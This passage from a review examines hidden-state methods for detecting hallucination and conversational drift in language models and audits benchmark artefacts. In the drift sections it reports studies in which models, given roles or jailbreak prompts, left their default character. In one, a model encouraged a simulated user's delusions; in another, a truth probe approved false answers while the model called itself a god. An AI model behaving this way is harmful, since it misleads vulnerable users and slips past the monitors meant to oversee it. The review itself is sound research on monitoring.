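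### The transport score and the localisation theorem

The theory behind these features uses optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For each step, *φ* combines the projected position, the displacement and the change in displacement. The transport score *S* measures the movement needed to spread this single point over the distribution of correct transitions. There is only one way to spread a single point over a distribution, so *S* is the average squared distance from the point to the correct transitions. If the correct values are 1 and 3 and the new value is 5, *S* is (16 + 4)/2 = 10.

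The score also equals a constant plus the squared distance from the average correct transition. In the example, it is 1 + (5 − 2)² = 10. When distances are weighted by the inverse covariance matrix, the squared distance is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The transport score is therefore a familiar location score applied to a vector that includes recent movement.

The localisation theorem says when the first score above a threshold will fall on the first error. It makes three assumptions:

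- Scores far above a typical level *m* are rare among the correct steps before the error.
- The first error scores at least *m* + *γ*, except with probability *β*.
- Every estimated score up to that point is within *γ*/4 of its true value, except with probability *ε*.

If the error is at step *n* and the threshold is *m* + *γ*/2, the probability of finding it exactly is at least

1 − *ε* − *β* − (*n* − 1) exp[−*c* min(*γ*²/16*ν*², *γ*/4*b*)]

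where *c*, *ν* and *b* describe how quickly high scores become rare among correct steps. Take *m* = 10 and *γ* = 8, which puts the threshold at 14. The first error has a true score of at least 18, so its estimate is at least 16 and crosses the threshold. A correct step can cross only if its true score is at least 12. The last term of the bound covers that risk, which grows with the number of steps checked before the error.

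The proof is sound, but it assumes a margin *γ*, and the experiments have to show whether real errors produce one. The theorem also concerns *S*, whereas both detectors apply a threshold to a neural network's output. The most direct evidence for a margin is that 83.9% of first-error steps lay outside one standard deviation of the correct steps. This criterion is easy to meet, since 61% of points in a two-dimensional normal distribution lie outside the one-standard-deviation ellipse. Later steps overlapped more with the correct region, so a score taken only at the end of a solution could miss an error that was visible when it happened.

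### Results on familiar datasets

Alvarez and Baheri tested both detectors on ProcessBench and PRM800K, which contain mathematical solutions with a label for each step, and on HaluEval and TruthfulQA. The labels belong to solutions and answers that come with the benchmarks, so these are essentially supplied-text tests. The AUROCs for classifying individual steps were:

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
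|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses test labels) | 0.910 | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Student | 0.750 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Token entropy | 0.571 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.644 |
| Perplexity | 0.512 | 0.458 | 0.484 | 0.671 |
| LLM-Check (attention) | 0.619 | 0.480 | 0.557 | 0.698 |

The percentages of solutions in which each method found the first error were:

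| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses test labels) | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Perplexity | 43.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 78.2 |
| LLM-Check (attention) | 43.8 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

On ProcessBench, the student had a much higher AUROC than token entropy but found the first error less often, in 34.4% of solutions compared with 46.3%. Perplexity and LLM-Check also found the first error more often than the student. A detector's AUROC improves with every wrong step it ranks highly, but a single false alarm before the first error makes localisation fail. The weak methods' accuracies may also be inflated if solutions without errors count, because a detector that never raises an alarm gets all of those right.

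The step-level AUROCs are also hard to interpret because Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong. In the shirt example, the labels would be correct, wrong, wrong, and a detector that used the step number as its score would rank the steps perfectly. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that uses only step number, which would show how much of the AUROC comes from this. Many HaluEval and TruthfulQA answers are a single sentence, so finding the first wrong step in those datasets is often the same task as judging the whole answer.

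### Why the teacher appears to transfer

When Alvarez and Baheri trained the detectors on one model and tested them on another, the teacher's performance barely changed. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.92 for every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and it found 72% to 78% of first errors. The student's AUROC was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on but only 0.33 to 0.59 on the others, where it found 27% to 35% of first errors.

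They also trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth:

| Held-out dataset | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC | Teacher, first errors found | Student, first errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.592 | 0.625 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 0.690 | 0.513 | 49.8% | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.583 | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.913 | 0.514 | 89.0% | 50.4% |

The student's AUROC on PRM800K fell from 0.998 to 0.513, so nearly everything it had learned about PRM800K was specific to that dataset. On ProcessBench, the student found slightly more first errors without training on that dataset (38.7%) than with it (34.4%), which suggests that it had learned little about locating errors there.

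Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the geometric signal is stable across models and datasets and that the difficulty is recovering it without labels. The teacher's results don't establish this. The teacher drops to 0.592 on ProcessBench, and it centres each test solution on the steps already labelled correct, which can by itself separate correct steps from wrong ones.

Suppose hidden states contain no information about errors, and each step's hidden state is the solution's topic plus independent random noise. The average of four correct steps still tends to lie closer to those four than to any other step, because it was computed from them. In each direction, the expected squared distance from the average is ¾ of the noise variance for a correct step and 1¼ times the noise variance for a wrong one. Over 16 directions, with normally distributed noise, distance from the average separates wrong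 steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC rises to 0.98 if only two steps are correct, and if only one is, the average is that step itself, so its distance is zero.

This leak works in any 16 directions and any model, so it would also produce stable scores across models. It can't explain all of the results, since it should have helped on held-out ProcessBench too. One could measure its effect by taking error-free solutions, labeling the later steps as wrong and running the teacher on them. If the teacher still separated the "wrong" steps, it would be detecting the labels.

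The student doesn't have this leak, but its score for step 3 can depend on step 10 because it is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the steps forwards and backwards. It is therefore not an online monitor, and Alvarez and Baheri describe it as a tool for use after generation.

### Scoring the reasoning as it unfolds

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a detector that uses only the text generated so far. They had three models answer questions that combine several facts or require difficult reasoning, and collected about 8,200 usable solutions. They counted each sentence as a step, and solutions averaged between 18 and 32 steps.

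The detector gives two scores at each step. The step score estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the cumulative score estimates whether the reasoning so far is still affected by one. For example, a model was asked when the person who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. It falsely wrote that Descartes was commonly known to have been born in the Netherlands, but later gave the right dates. Both scores should rise at the false sentence, the step score sharply, and the cumulative score should fall once the model has recovered.

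The step score comes from a probe that takes a weighted average of the current sentence's hidden states, in which the last token counts 2.7 times as much as the first. The cumulative score comes from a second probe that takes the same average and the step score. Training penalizes a cumulative score that is lower than the step score, and the penalty is largest when the step score is high. If the step score is 0.9 and the cumulative score is 0.4, the penalty is 0.5² × 0.9² = 0.20. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.2² × 0.3² = 0.004. The second probe has no memory of its earlier outputs, so both scores depend on the hidden states' position at each step, and the detector never measures movement between steps.

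Lu and colleagues compared this with probes on a plain average of every token so far:

| Target and input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in current step, plain average | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Error in current step, weighted average of that step | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Cumulative state at all steps, plain average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cumulative state at all steps, full method | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
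| Wrong final answer, plain average | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Wrong final answer, full method | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Concentrating on the current step helps to detect new errors, because a plain average over everything so far gives the latest sentence little weight in a long solution. Hidden states also did better than token probabilities. On Llama, they scored 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a probe that used only statistics of the token probabilities within each step. The cumulative score was barely better than the plain average, except at predicting Llama's final answers.

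In the first third of Llama's solutions, the step probes caught only 31% to 34% of wrong steps at a threshold of 0.5, compared with over 80% in the last third. Precision stayed near 0.75 throughout. Detection accuracy on Llama's final answers was 78%, but about 73% of those answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would have been almost as accurate.

All of these results are harder to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps after being told whether the final answer was right. When the answer was wrong, Claude had to find a turning point in the reasoning. The researchers discarded solutions whose last cumulative label did not match the final answer. Human experts checked a 5% sample and agreed with over 96% of the labels. But a label made in hindsight can depend on what happened later, so a detector trained on such labels partly learns to predict the outcome.

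### Failing steps in models' own reasoning

Another way to label steps is to check whether the model can still reach the right answer from them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) restarted Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters from many points in their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, sampled between 4 and 16 continuations from each point, and counted how many ended correctly. The failing step is the first one from which this success rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the solution. For example, if a model makes a sign error at step 5 and never corrects it, step 5 will usually be the failing step, but if it would often correct the error at step 6, the failing step comes later or doesn't exist.

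A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. Eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, gave AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The probe was least useful on wrong solutions that contained a failing step, which are the ones where a localiser would be needed. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 81% of these for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions from which the model could still have recovered at every point tested.

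Subhnil and colleagues then trained a probe to find the failing step itself and compared it with a rule that uses only the length of the solution. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one, so the rule always picks the step at the same fraction of the length. On 2,289 of the smaller model's solutions, the probe's pick was within two steps of the failing step no more often than the rule's in any of ten training runs. A combination of five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates success rates, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

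They also tried an untrained distance score, which measures how far each step lies from the steps of correct solutions to the same problem. On 76 solutions, its AUROC was near 0.5 at every layer tested. The score resembles the distance in GeoReason's teacher, but it doesn't use labels from the solution under test.

These failures may have other causes. Labels based on 4 to 16 continuations are noisy, and in about half the solutions the hidden state stored for the last step came from an earlier step. The target also differs from the first invalid step, so the result doesn't directly contradict Alvarez and Baheri, but it does show why a comparison with step number or length is necessary. A monitor that runs during generation also can't determine this target exactly from the text so far, because whether an error is fatal can depend on what the model writes next.

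### Scores for whole texts and single tokens

Two other papers describe their signals as trajectories or sequences, although neither method works with reasoning steps. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) arranges the hidden states of a text's tokens at one layer as the columns of a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the states extend along successive perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values at least 1/*τ* of the largest. For example, if the singular values are 100, 20, 12 and 4 and *τ* = 10, the cut-off is 10 and the score is 3. The researchers expect false claims to raise the score, because the model may represent both the claim and information that conflicts with it.

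The D-Score doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, although Raimondi and colleagues call the sequence of hidden states a trajectory. The score is computed from the singular values of a matrix with one column per token, and shuffling the columns doesn't change those values. It measures how spread out the hidden states are, and because it gives only one number per text, it can't show where an error occurs.

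The results were modest, even with the best layer chosen for each model. On FAVA, a collection of model-written texts with marked factual errors, AUROC was 0.63 for Llama-2-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3-8B and 0.64 for Vicuna-7B. On RAGTruth summaries it was 0.57 to 0.62. At a threshold that flagged about 5% of FAVA texts without hallucinations, the score caught 13% to 18% of those with hallucinations. It beat an earlier spectral score in every case. The other comparisons on FAVA are less reliable because three baselines have identical AUROCs for Llama-2 and Llama-3, which looks like a copying error.

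Text length could explain part of the signal. A text of 20 tokens can't have a D-Score above 20, and longer texts have more room for varied content and more chances to contain an error. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest calibrating the score separately for different lengths.

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, obtained better results on RAGTruth without hidden states. The detector describes each word of an answer by 33 features, including whether the word appears in the source document, whether the source supports the sentence, and how surprising a small outside model finds the word. A recurrent network then reads the features in both directions. Itkin also trained probes on the hidden states of the two models that had written the answers, taken from four layers:

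| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Recurrent network on hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Recurrent network on 33 external features | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Recurrent network on both | 0.748 | 0.793 |

Hidden states scored lower than the external features even with the best choice of layer. On a smaller set of Llama's answers, Itkin tried all 32 layers separately. The best layer scored 0.590 with a recurrent network, even though Itkin chose it using the test data. A learned combination of all layers scored 0.562, and the external features scored 0.747 on the same answers.

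Itkin's result shows that a hidden-state detector for answers based on documents has to beat a direct check against the document. Itkin's conclusion that the model's hidden states don't reliably encode whether it is hallucinating is too strong. Adding hidden states to the external features lowered the score, but extra inputs can't remove information, so the network must have had trouble learning from 16,384 additional numbers per token. The external features also compare the answer with its source directly, which is how RAGTruth defines an error. Gupta and Buscaldi's simple probe had a much higher AUROC in a different token-level test.

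The same study measured how much word order contributes. With the external features, the recurrent network scored 0.840 on the full test set, but 0.791 when trained and tested on shuffled words. Order probably helps because hallucinations cluster. After a hallucinated word, the next word was also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after one that was not. A network can therefore judge a word more accurately by using the evidence on its neighbours, even without any signal from the movement of hidden states.

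GeoReason's student can benefit in the same way, since every step after the first error has the same label as the step before it. Part of the benefit also depends on reading ahead. A forward-only version of Itkin's network scored 0.802, and a monitor running during generation would also have to be forward-only.

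## Experiments on gradual drift over a conversation

In a conversation, both the user's messages and the model's own text move the hidden states. Studies of drift usually reduce each turn (a user message and the model's reply) to one hidden state and test whether these states move away from the starting point over the conversation.

### Following a projection from turn to turn

Researchers first choose a reference direction *v* in latent space, such as the difference between the average polite response and the average rude one. At each turn they take a hidden state *h*. It may be the average over the reply's tokens, or the state at the last token of the user's message, which exists before the model writes anything. They then compute the projection

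*p* = *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖

which measures how far *h* lies along *v*. Movement at right angles to *v* doesn't change *p*, so a steady projection doesn't mean that the hidden states are standing still.

Here are two invented series for a model whose projection normally stays between 9 and 11:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
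| Slow trend | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

An alarm for changes of more than 3 in one turn catches the jump at turn 5 but misses the slow trend. An alarm for values below 5.5 catches the jump at turn 5 and the trend at turn 6. A cumulative sum adds up how far each value falls below a chosen level, here 9. For the slow trend, the sum is 1 at turn 3, 3 at turn 4 and 6 at turn 5, so an alarm set at 5 goes off one turn earlier than the alarm for values below 5.5. However, several mildly unusual turns in a row, such as a long exchange about poetry, can also set it off.

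*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had a language model play the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and projected its messages onto a "user role" direction. The projection declined gradually over the conversations with each of the four prompts given to the model. The decline shows that the model resembled a user less and less, but not that it wrote anything false.

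### A direction for hallucination

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the directions of character traits, including hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses this method. It requires five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one pair for hallucination, one prompt tells the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know something, and the other tells it to acknowledge its limitations. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 responses. The direction is the average hidden state of the responses to the first kind of prompt minus the average for the second kind.

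This direction therefore separates responses where the model was told to bluff from those where it was told to be candid. The two sets probably differ in confidence and detail as well as in truth. Ordinary hallucinations occur without any instruction to bluff, often in the same tone as correct answers.

The hallucination direction does have some connection with accuracy. Izawa and colleagues pushed hidden states along six trait directions, and only the hallucination direction lowered scores on the MMLU exam by more than 0.5%. But because they pushed the model deliberately, the result doesn't show that its everyday errors lie in the same direction.

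Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested whether projections can predict a trait before the model responds. They built directions for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then had another model write 25 new system prompts per trait, five at each of five intensity levels. They projected the hidden state of each prompt's last token onto that trait's direction and measured R², the share of the variation in the projections that the requested level explained. R² was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination (a correlation of 0.58).

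Even that figure describes the level of hallucination the prompt requested, not how often the model made something up. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently and that safety training may have distorted the examples. Using the layer with the best average over all eight traits may also have contributed. They also noticed that shorter prompts gave larger scores for equivalent content. This is a problem for measuring drift, because the text before each reply grows with every turn.

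Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) extended their method to conversations in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They updated the projections of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after every user message and displayed them beside the chat. In a randomised study with 246 participants, the display helped people anticipate and judge the chatbot's behaviour. The validation covered six traits, none of them hallucination, and R² was at least 0.90 for each. It used system prompts followed by single questions, so it doesn't establish that a score means the same at turn 12 as at turn 1.

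Researchers need to check how well each direction tracks the trait it is named after. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a direction for impoliteness identified contemptuous responses with an AUROC of 0.98, but a direction for sycophancy reached only 0.57 at distinguishing responses that strongly pushed back against the user from those that didn't push back at all.

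### Leaving the default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states of each role's responses. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's default behaviour minus the average over the roles, so a falling projection onto it means the model is leaving its default character.

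Three other models then acted as users, in 100 conversations per subject area with up to 15 turns each. All three target models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

Most of this movement may follow what the user has just written. A numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply. It explained only 10% of the change since the previous reply, but that change also depends on where the previous reply was. If a user gradually turns to more personal subjects, the projection can fall gradually even if nothing accumulates inside the model. Starting a new conversation with a message from late in the original one would help separate the two explanations. If the projection is just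 as low there, the earlier turns weren't needed to produce it.

To measure the consequences, Lu and colleagues put a model in a role in the first turn and made one of 440 harmful requests in the second. The projection after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the default end were rarely harmful, but distance alone did not determine the outcome. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon complied more often.

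The researchers also set a minimum for the projection. Whenever the projection fell below it, they added just enough of the axis to the hidden state to bring it back to the minimum. With a minimum of 5, for example, they would raise a projection of 2 to 5 and leave a projection of 7 unchanged. Doing this at several layers cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance. The axis therefore affects harmful behaviour and doesn't only reflect the topic.

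None of these experiments measured how often a model hallucinated as it drifted, although some examples involve false statements. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from its default, gave it the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In a long conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions, but it did not do so with the minimum in place. A model playing a human will naturally invent a biography, so examples like these provide little evidence about whether the axis could be used to detect a wrong date in an ordinary answer.

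### Bending and spreading across turns

*Geometry of Divergence* computes two trajectory signals from the hidden state at the last token of each user message, taken from one middle layer, without using a named direction. Temporal curvature is the cosine between the last two displacements, which is the directional curvature from the layer experiments applied to turns. The variance slope measures whether the states spread out as the conversation proceeds. If the states are 0, 2 and 4, the variance is 2 after two turns and 4 after three, so the slope is 2. If they are 0, 4 and 2, the variance falls from 8 to 4, so the slope is −4.

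The study used mathematics and coding problems that a user reveals piece by piece, and customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, in which the model can look up and change records. It labelled each conversation by whether the model completed the task, and a model can fail a task without hallucinating. Average curvature was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed conversations than in successful ones across all six combinations of task and model. Variance slopes were also lower in failed conversations, though the difference was not statistically significant for either model on the airline tasks. The study gives no AUROC for these differences between group averages.

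Most of the curvatures were negative. The researchers interpret this as the model reversing direction, but unrelated hidden states would also produce negative curvature. If each state were a random point around a fixed centre, a step away from the centre would tend to be followed by a step back, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the cosine between consecutive steps would be close to −0.5. A random walk would give a cosine close to zero. More negative curvature in failed conversations could therefore mean that each state depends less on the previous one, without any reversal of the reasoning.

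Failed conversations were also longer, because models retried and got stuck. To account for this, the researchers took exactly one hidden state per turn and numbered the turns. This removes the effect of length only when the study compares successful and failed conversations at the same turn, as it does for the mathematics problems. An average over a whole conversation still includes more late turns when the conversation is longer.

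Failed and successful conversations also differed in the actions they contained. On the airline tasks, 24% of three-action sequences in failed conversations were three replies to the user in a row, with no look-up or change of records, compared with 9% in successful ones. Comparing only sequences of the same type helps control for this difference. The signals separated success from failure well in sequences of three replies, but poorly in sequences made up mostly of look-ups.

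Finally, the researchers used the signals to decide when the model should write out extended reasoning before acting. All the triggered policies also used extended reasoning on the first two turns, when curvature does not yet exist. These are the averages over two models and two kinds of customer-service task:

| When the model uses extended reasoning | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
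| Never | 24.1% | 105,000 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,000 |
| Always | 35.3% | 104,000 |
| First two turns, then when variance slope is high | 38.1% | 95,000 |
| First two turns, then when curvature is low | 39.4% | 92,000 |
| First two turns, then when a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.7% | 96,000 |

The study's main result is a rise from 24.1% with no extended reasoning to 39.6% with the better of the two geometric triggers in each setting. About two thirds of that gain comes from the first two turns. Curvature adds 4.5 points, with a threshold that differed between settings.

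The triggers may not work by detecting trouble. The variance trigger raised the success rate even though it fires when the slope is high and failed conversations had lower slopes. The smaller model completed 39.3% of the shop tasks with extended reasoning before each look-up, almost the same as the 39.7% with the curvature trigger. A trigger that fired equally often but at random turns would show how much the timing matters.

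### Drift without error, and error without drift

A request for fiction can move hidden states in the same direction as hallucination does. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) found that the creativity and hallucination directions partly align in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Pushing the models towards creativity made their stories more surprising and their TriviaQA answers less accurate. If a user asks for a ghost story in the middle of a factual conversation, a monitor that follows the hallucination direction may therefore flag the story as a hallucination.

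The opposite failure is more serious. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included "opposite day" prompts in some training examples so that the probe couldn't just learn which answer the model would give. They then replayed conversations and measured a margin, the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. If the scores are 3 and −2, the margin is 5. If they change to −1 and 2, the margin is −3, which means the probe now scores the false answer higher.

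In one conversation, the model began to describe the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones. A monitor using this probe would have approved the false answers.

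Lampinen and colleagues also ran controls for topic and role. Science-fiction stories on strange subjects changed the margins much less than conversations in which the model itself took a position. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the margin moved back and forth with the side it was arguing. A live conversation with Gemma gave similar results to a replayed script, so the change did not depend on who wrote the text. The shift therefore seems to come mainly from the role the model is playing. The researchers tested only a few conversations because each needs its own questions. They found little change in the smallest Gemma model.

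These studies do less to control for length. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in behaviour during long coding sessions and compares each session with one containing filler text. Projecting the hidden states from both sessions would show how much of a trend comes from the amount of text alone.

A model can also become much less accurate while its replies look steady. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track changing quantities, such as warehouse stock, and every turn had an exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. The replies' internal coherence and their agreement with repeated samples fell far less, and the wording of repeated samples became more alike. Şenol applied cumulative sums and other alarms to such measures, with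 thresholds set on conversations in which no change was scheduled. No alarm gave a reliable early warning across models, although the tests could detect only very large drops within a single conversation.

Şenol's measures use only text, so hidden states might still reveal the decline. Testing drift as a warning of hallucination requires turn-by-turn labels of factual errors, which none of the hidden-state studies above has. Şenol's conversations have such labels, and *DialFork* (2026) marks the turn at which a dialogue first departs from the procedure it should follow. Tests of hidden-state monitors on these dialogues should also include trivial rules for comparison, because a rule that always picks the first turn in *DialFork* is off by only 5.6 turns on average.

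## Audits of the benchmarks and labels

A detector can score well just by recognising which model wrote an answer, as in Alvi and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, where one small model had written all the incorrect answers. Such a detector is useless in a live system, where a single model writes every answer. The same problem arises if the hallucinated answers are longer, or use different words, for reasons unrelated to their being false.

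### How HaluEval's answers differ

The right and hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question-answering part also come from different sources. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took the questions and right answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA. ChatGPT then wrote two hallucinated answers to each question and kept the more plausible one.

The two groups can also differ in length, because ChatGPT's instructions allowed a hallucinated answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is two words long. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example that asks what city two New York skyscrapers are in. The hallucinated answer is a complete sentence that places both buildings in Albany, although a city name alone would answer the question. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), an audit of labels and answer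 lengths, also found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer.

### Near-perfect probes on quantised models

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reported some of the highest scores on HaluEval. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in quantised form, with their weights rounded to four bits so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. Each model read 400 items per dataset, about half of them true, and a linear probe classified each item from the hidden state of its last token. These are the ranges of AUROC over the three models:

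| Dataset | Linear probe, best layer | EigenScore | Agreement in meaning between samples | Spread of attention, best of three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.90–0.92 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.997–0.998 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.87–0.94 |
| FEVER | 0.92–0.96 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.43–0.47 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.00 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64–0.77 |

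The HaluEval test set had about 80 items, which form about 1,600 pairs of one true and one hallucinated answer. An AUROC of 0.998 means the probe ranked only about three of these pairs in the wrong order.

The benchmark supplied all the answers, so the probe could have scored 0.998 by recognising their form. If most hallucinated answers are sentences that end in a full stop and most correct answers are bare names, the last token is almost enough to predict the label. Aiersilan's probes include one at layer 0, where the vector depends only on the token's identity. Its score is the natural baseline for the 0.998 because it would show how well a probe can do from the last token alone.

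The attention result also suggests that surface features matter. The spread of attention is high when the last token attends to many earlier tokens about equally, and on HaluEval it worked best in the first layer. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But first-layer attention is computed before the model has combined information from different tokens, so it can depend on whether the answer's last token also occurs in the passage or is a full stop, and hardly on whether the answer is true.

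The sampling methods score near 0.5 for a different reason. EigenScore uses only the model's own sampled answers, not the answer under test. The true and the hallucinated answer to a question therefore get about the same score, and the method can't rank one above the other. Aiersilan also makes this point, and attributes the low scores to the design of the test rather than to the methods. The gap between 0.998 and 0.53 is therefore weak evidence of which method would work better on a model's own answers.

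Repeated items may also explain the perfect scores on synthetic facts. Aiersilan describes 78 facts with one true and one false item each, or 156 items, but reports results on 400. Unless the extra items came from elsewhere, the set must contain repeats, and most test items would then have an exact copy in the training data.

Aiersilan concludes that probing remains effective in quantised models. This is reasonable for supplied text, but Aiersilan lists freely generated answers as untested. Lee and colleagues found that the score of a direction fitted to supplied answers fell to 0.477 on freely generated ones.

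### Twenty-two methods on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu set out to measure how much of the reported progress comes from such flaws. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and four of these methods on eleven other models with two of the datasets. The twelve models come from six families and have between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters.

They divide the datasets into two groups. The first is HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of questions about legal cases, where they say the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. The second is RAGTruth and HaluBench (questions with supporting passages), which they class as live generation. TruthfulQA contributed 1,634 examples and the other datasets about 500 each.

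The audit's control compares the wording of hallucinated and reference answers, without using hidden states. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the two answers. If a detector scores within 0.05 of the control, the audit counts its result as an artefact of the dataset.

These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the methods:

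| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-layer difference probe | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Probe on concatenated layers | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Variance over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Change from before to after the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
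| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift (angle between two layers) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text similarity control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |

The inter-layer difference probe appears to do very well on HaluEval, but the text control does slightly better. The probe's score falls from 0.96 to 0.62 on freely generated responses, which is the paper's most direct evidence that ready-made answers inflate scores. Wording may not account for the whole fall, because labelling mistakes would also lower the score, and the paper doesn't explain how the freely generated responses were labelled.

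They conclude from the remaining results that most published methods perform near chance once a test removes the artefacts. The exceptions are trained probes on the upper layers, which reach 0.91 on HaluBench. They report that all methods are near chance on RAGTruth.

### Differences between layers compared with the layers themselves

The difference probe's four layers lie at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. Besides the differences between their hidden states, averaged over the response's tokens, it gets the length of each difference and the cosine similarity of each pair. The comparison probe simply concatenates the averaged states from the first three of these depths. The average AUROCs over twelve models were:

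| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-layer difference probe | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Probe on concatenated layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.539 | 0.557 |

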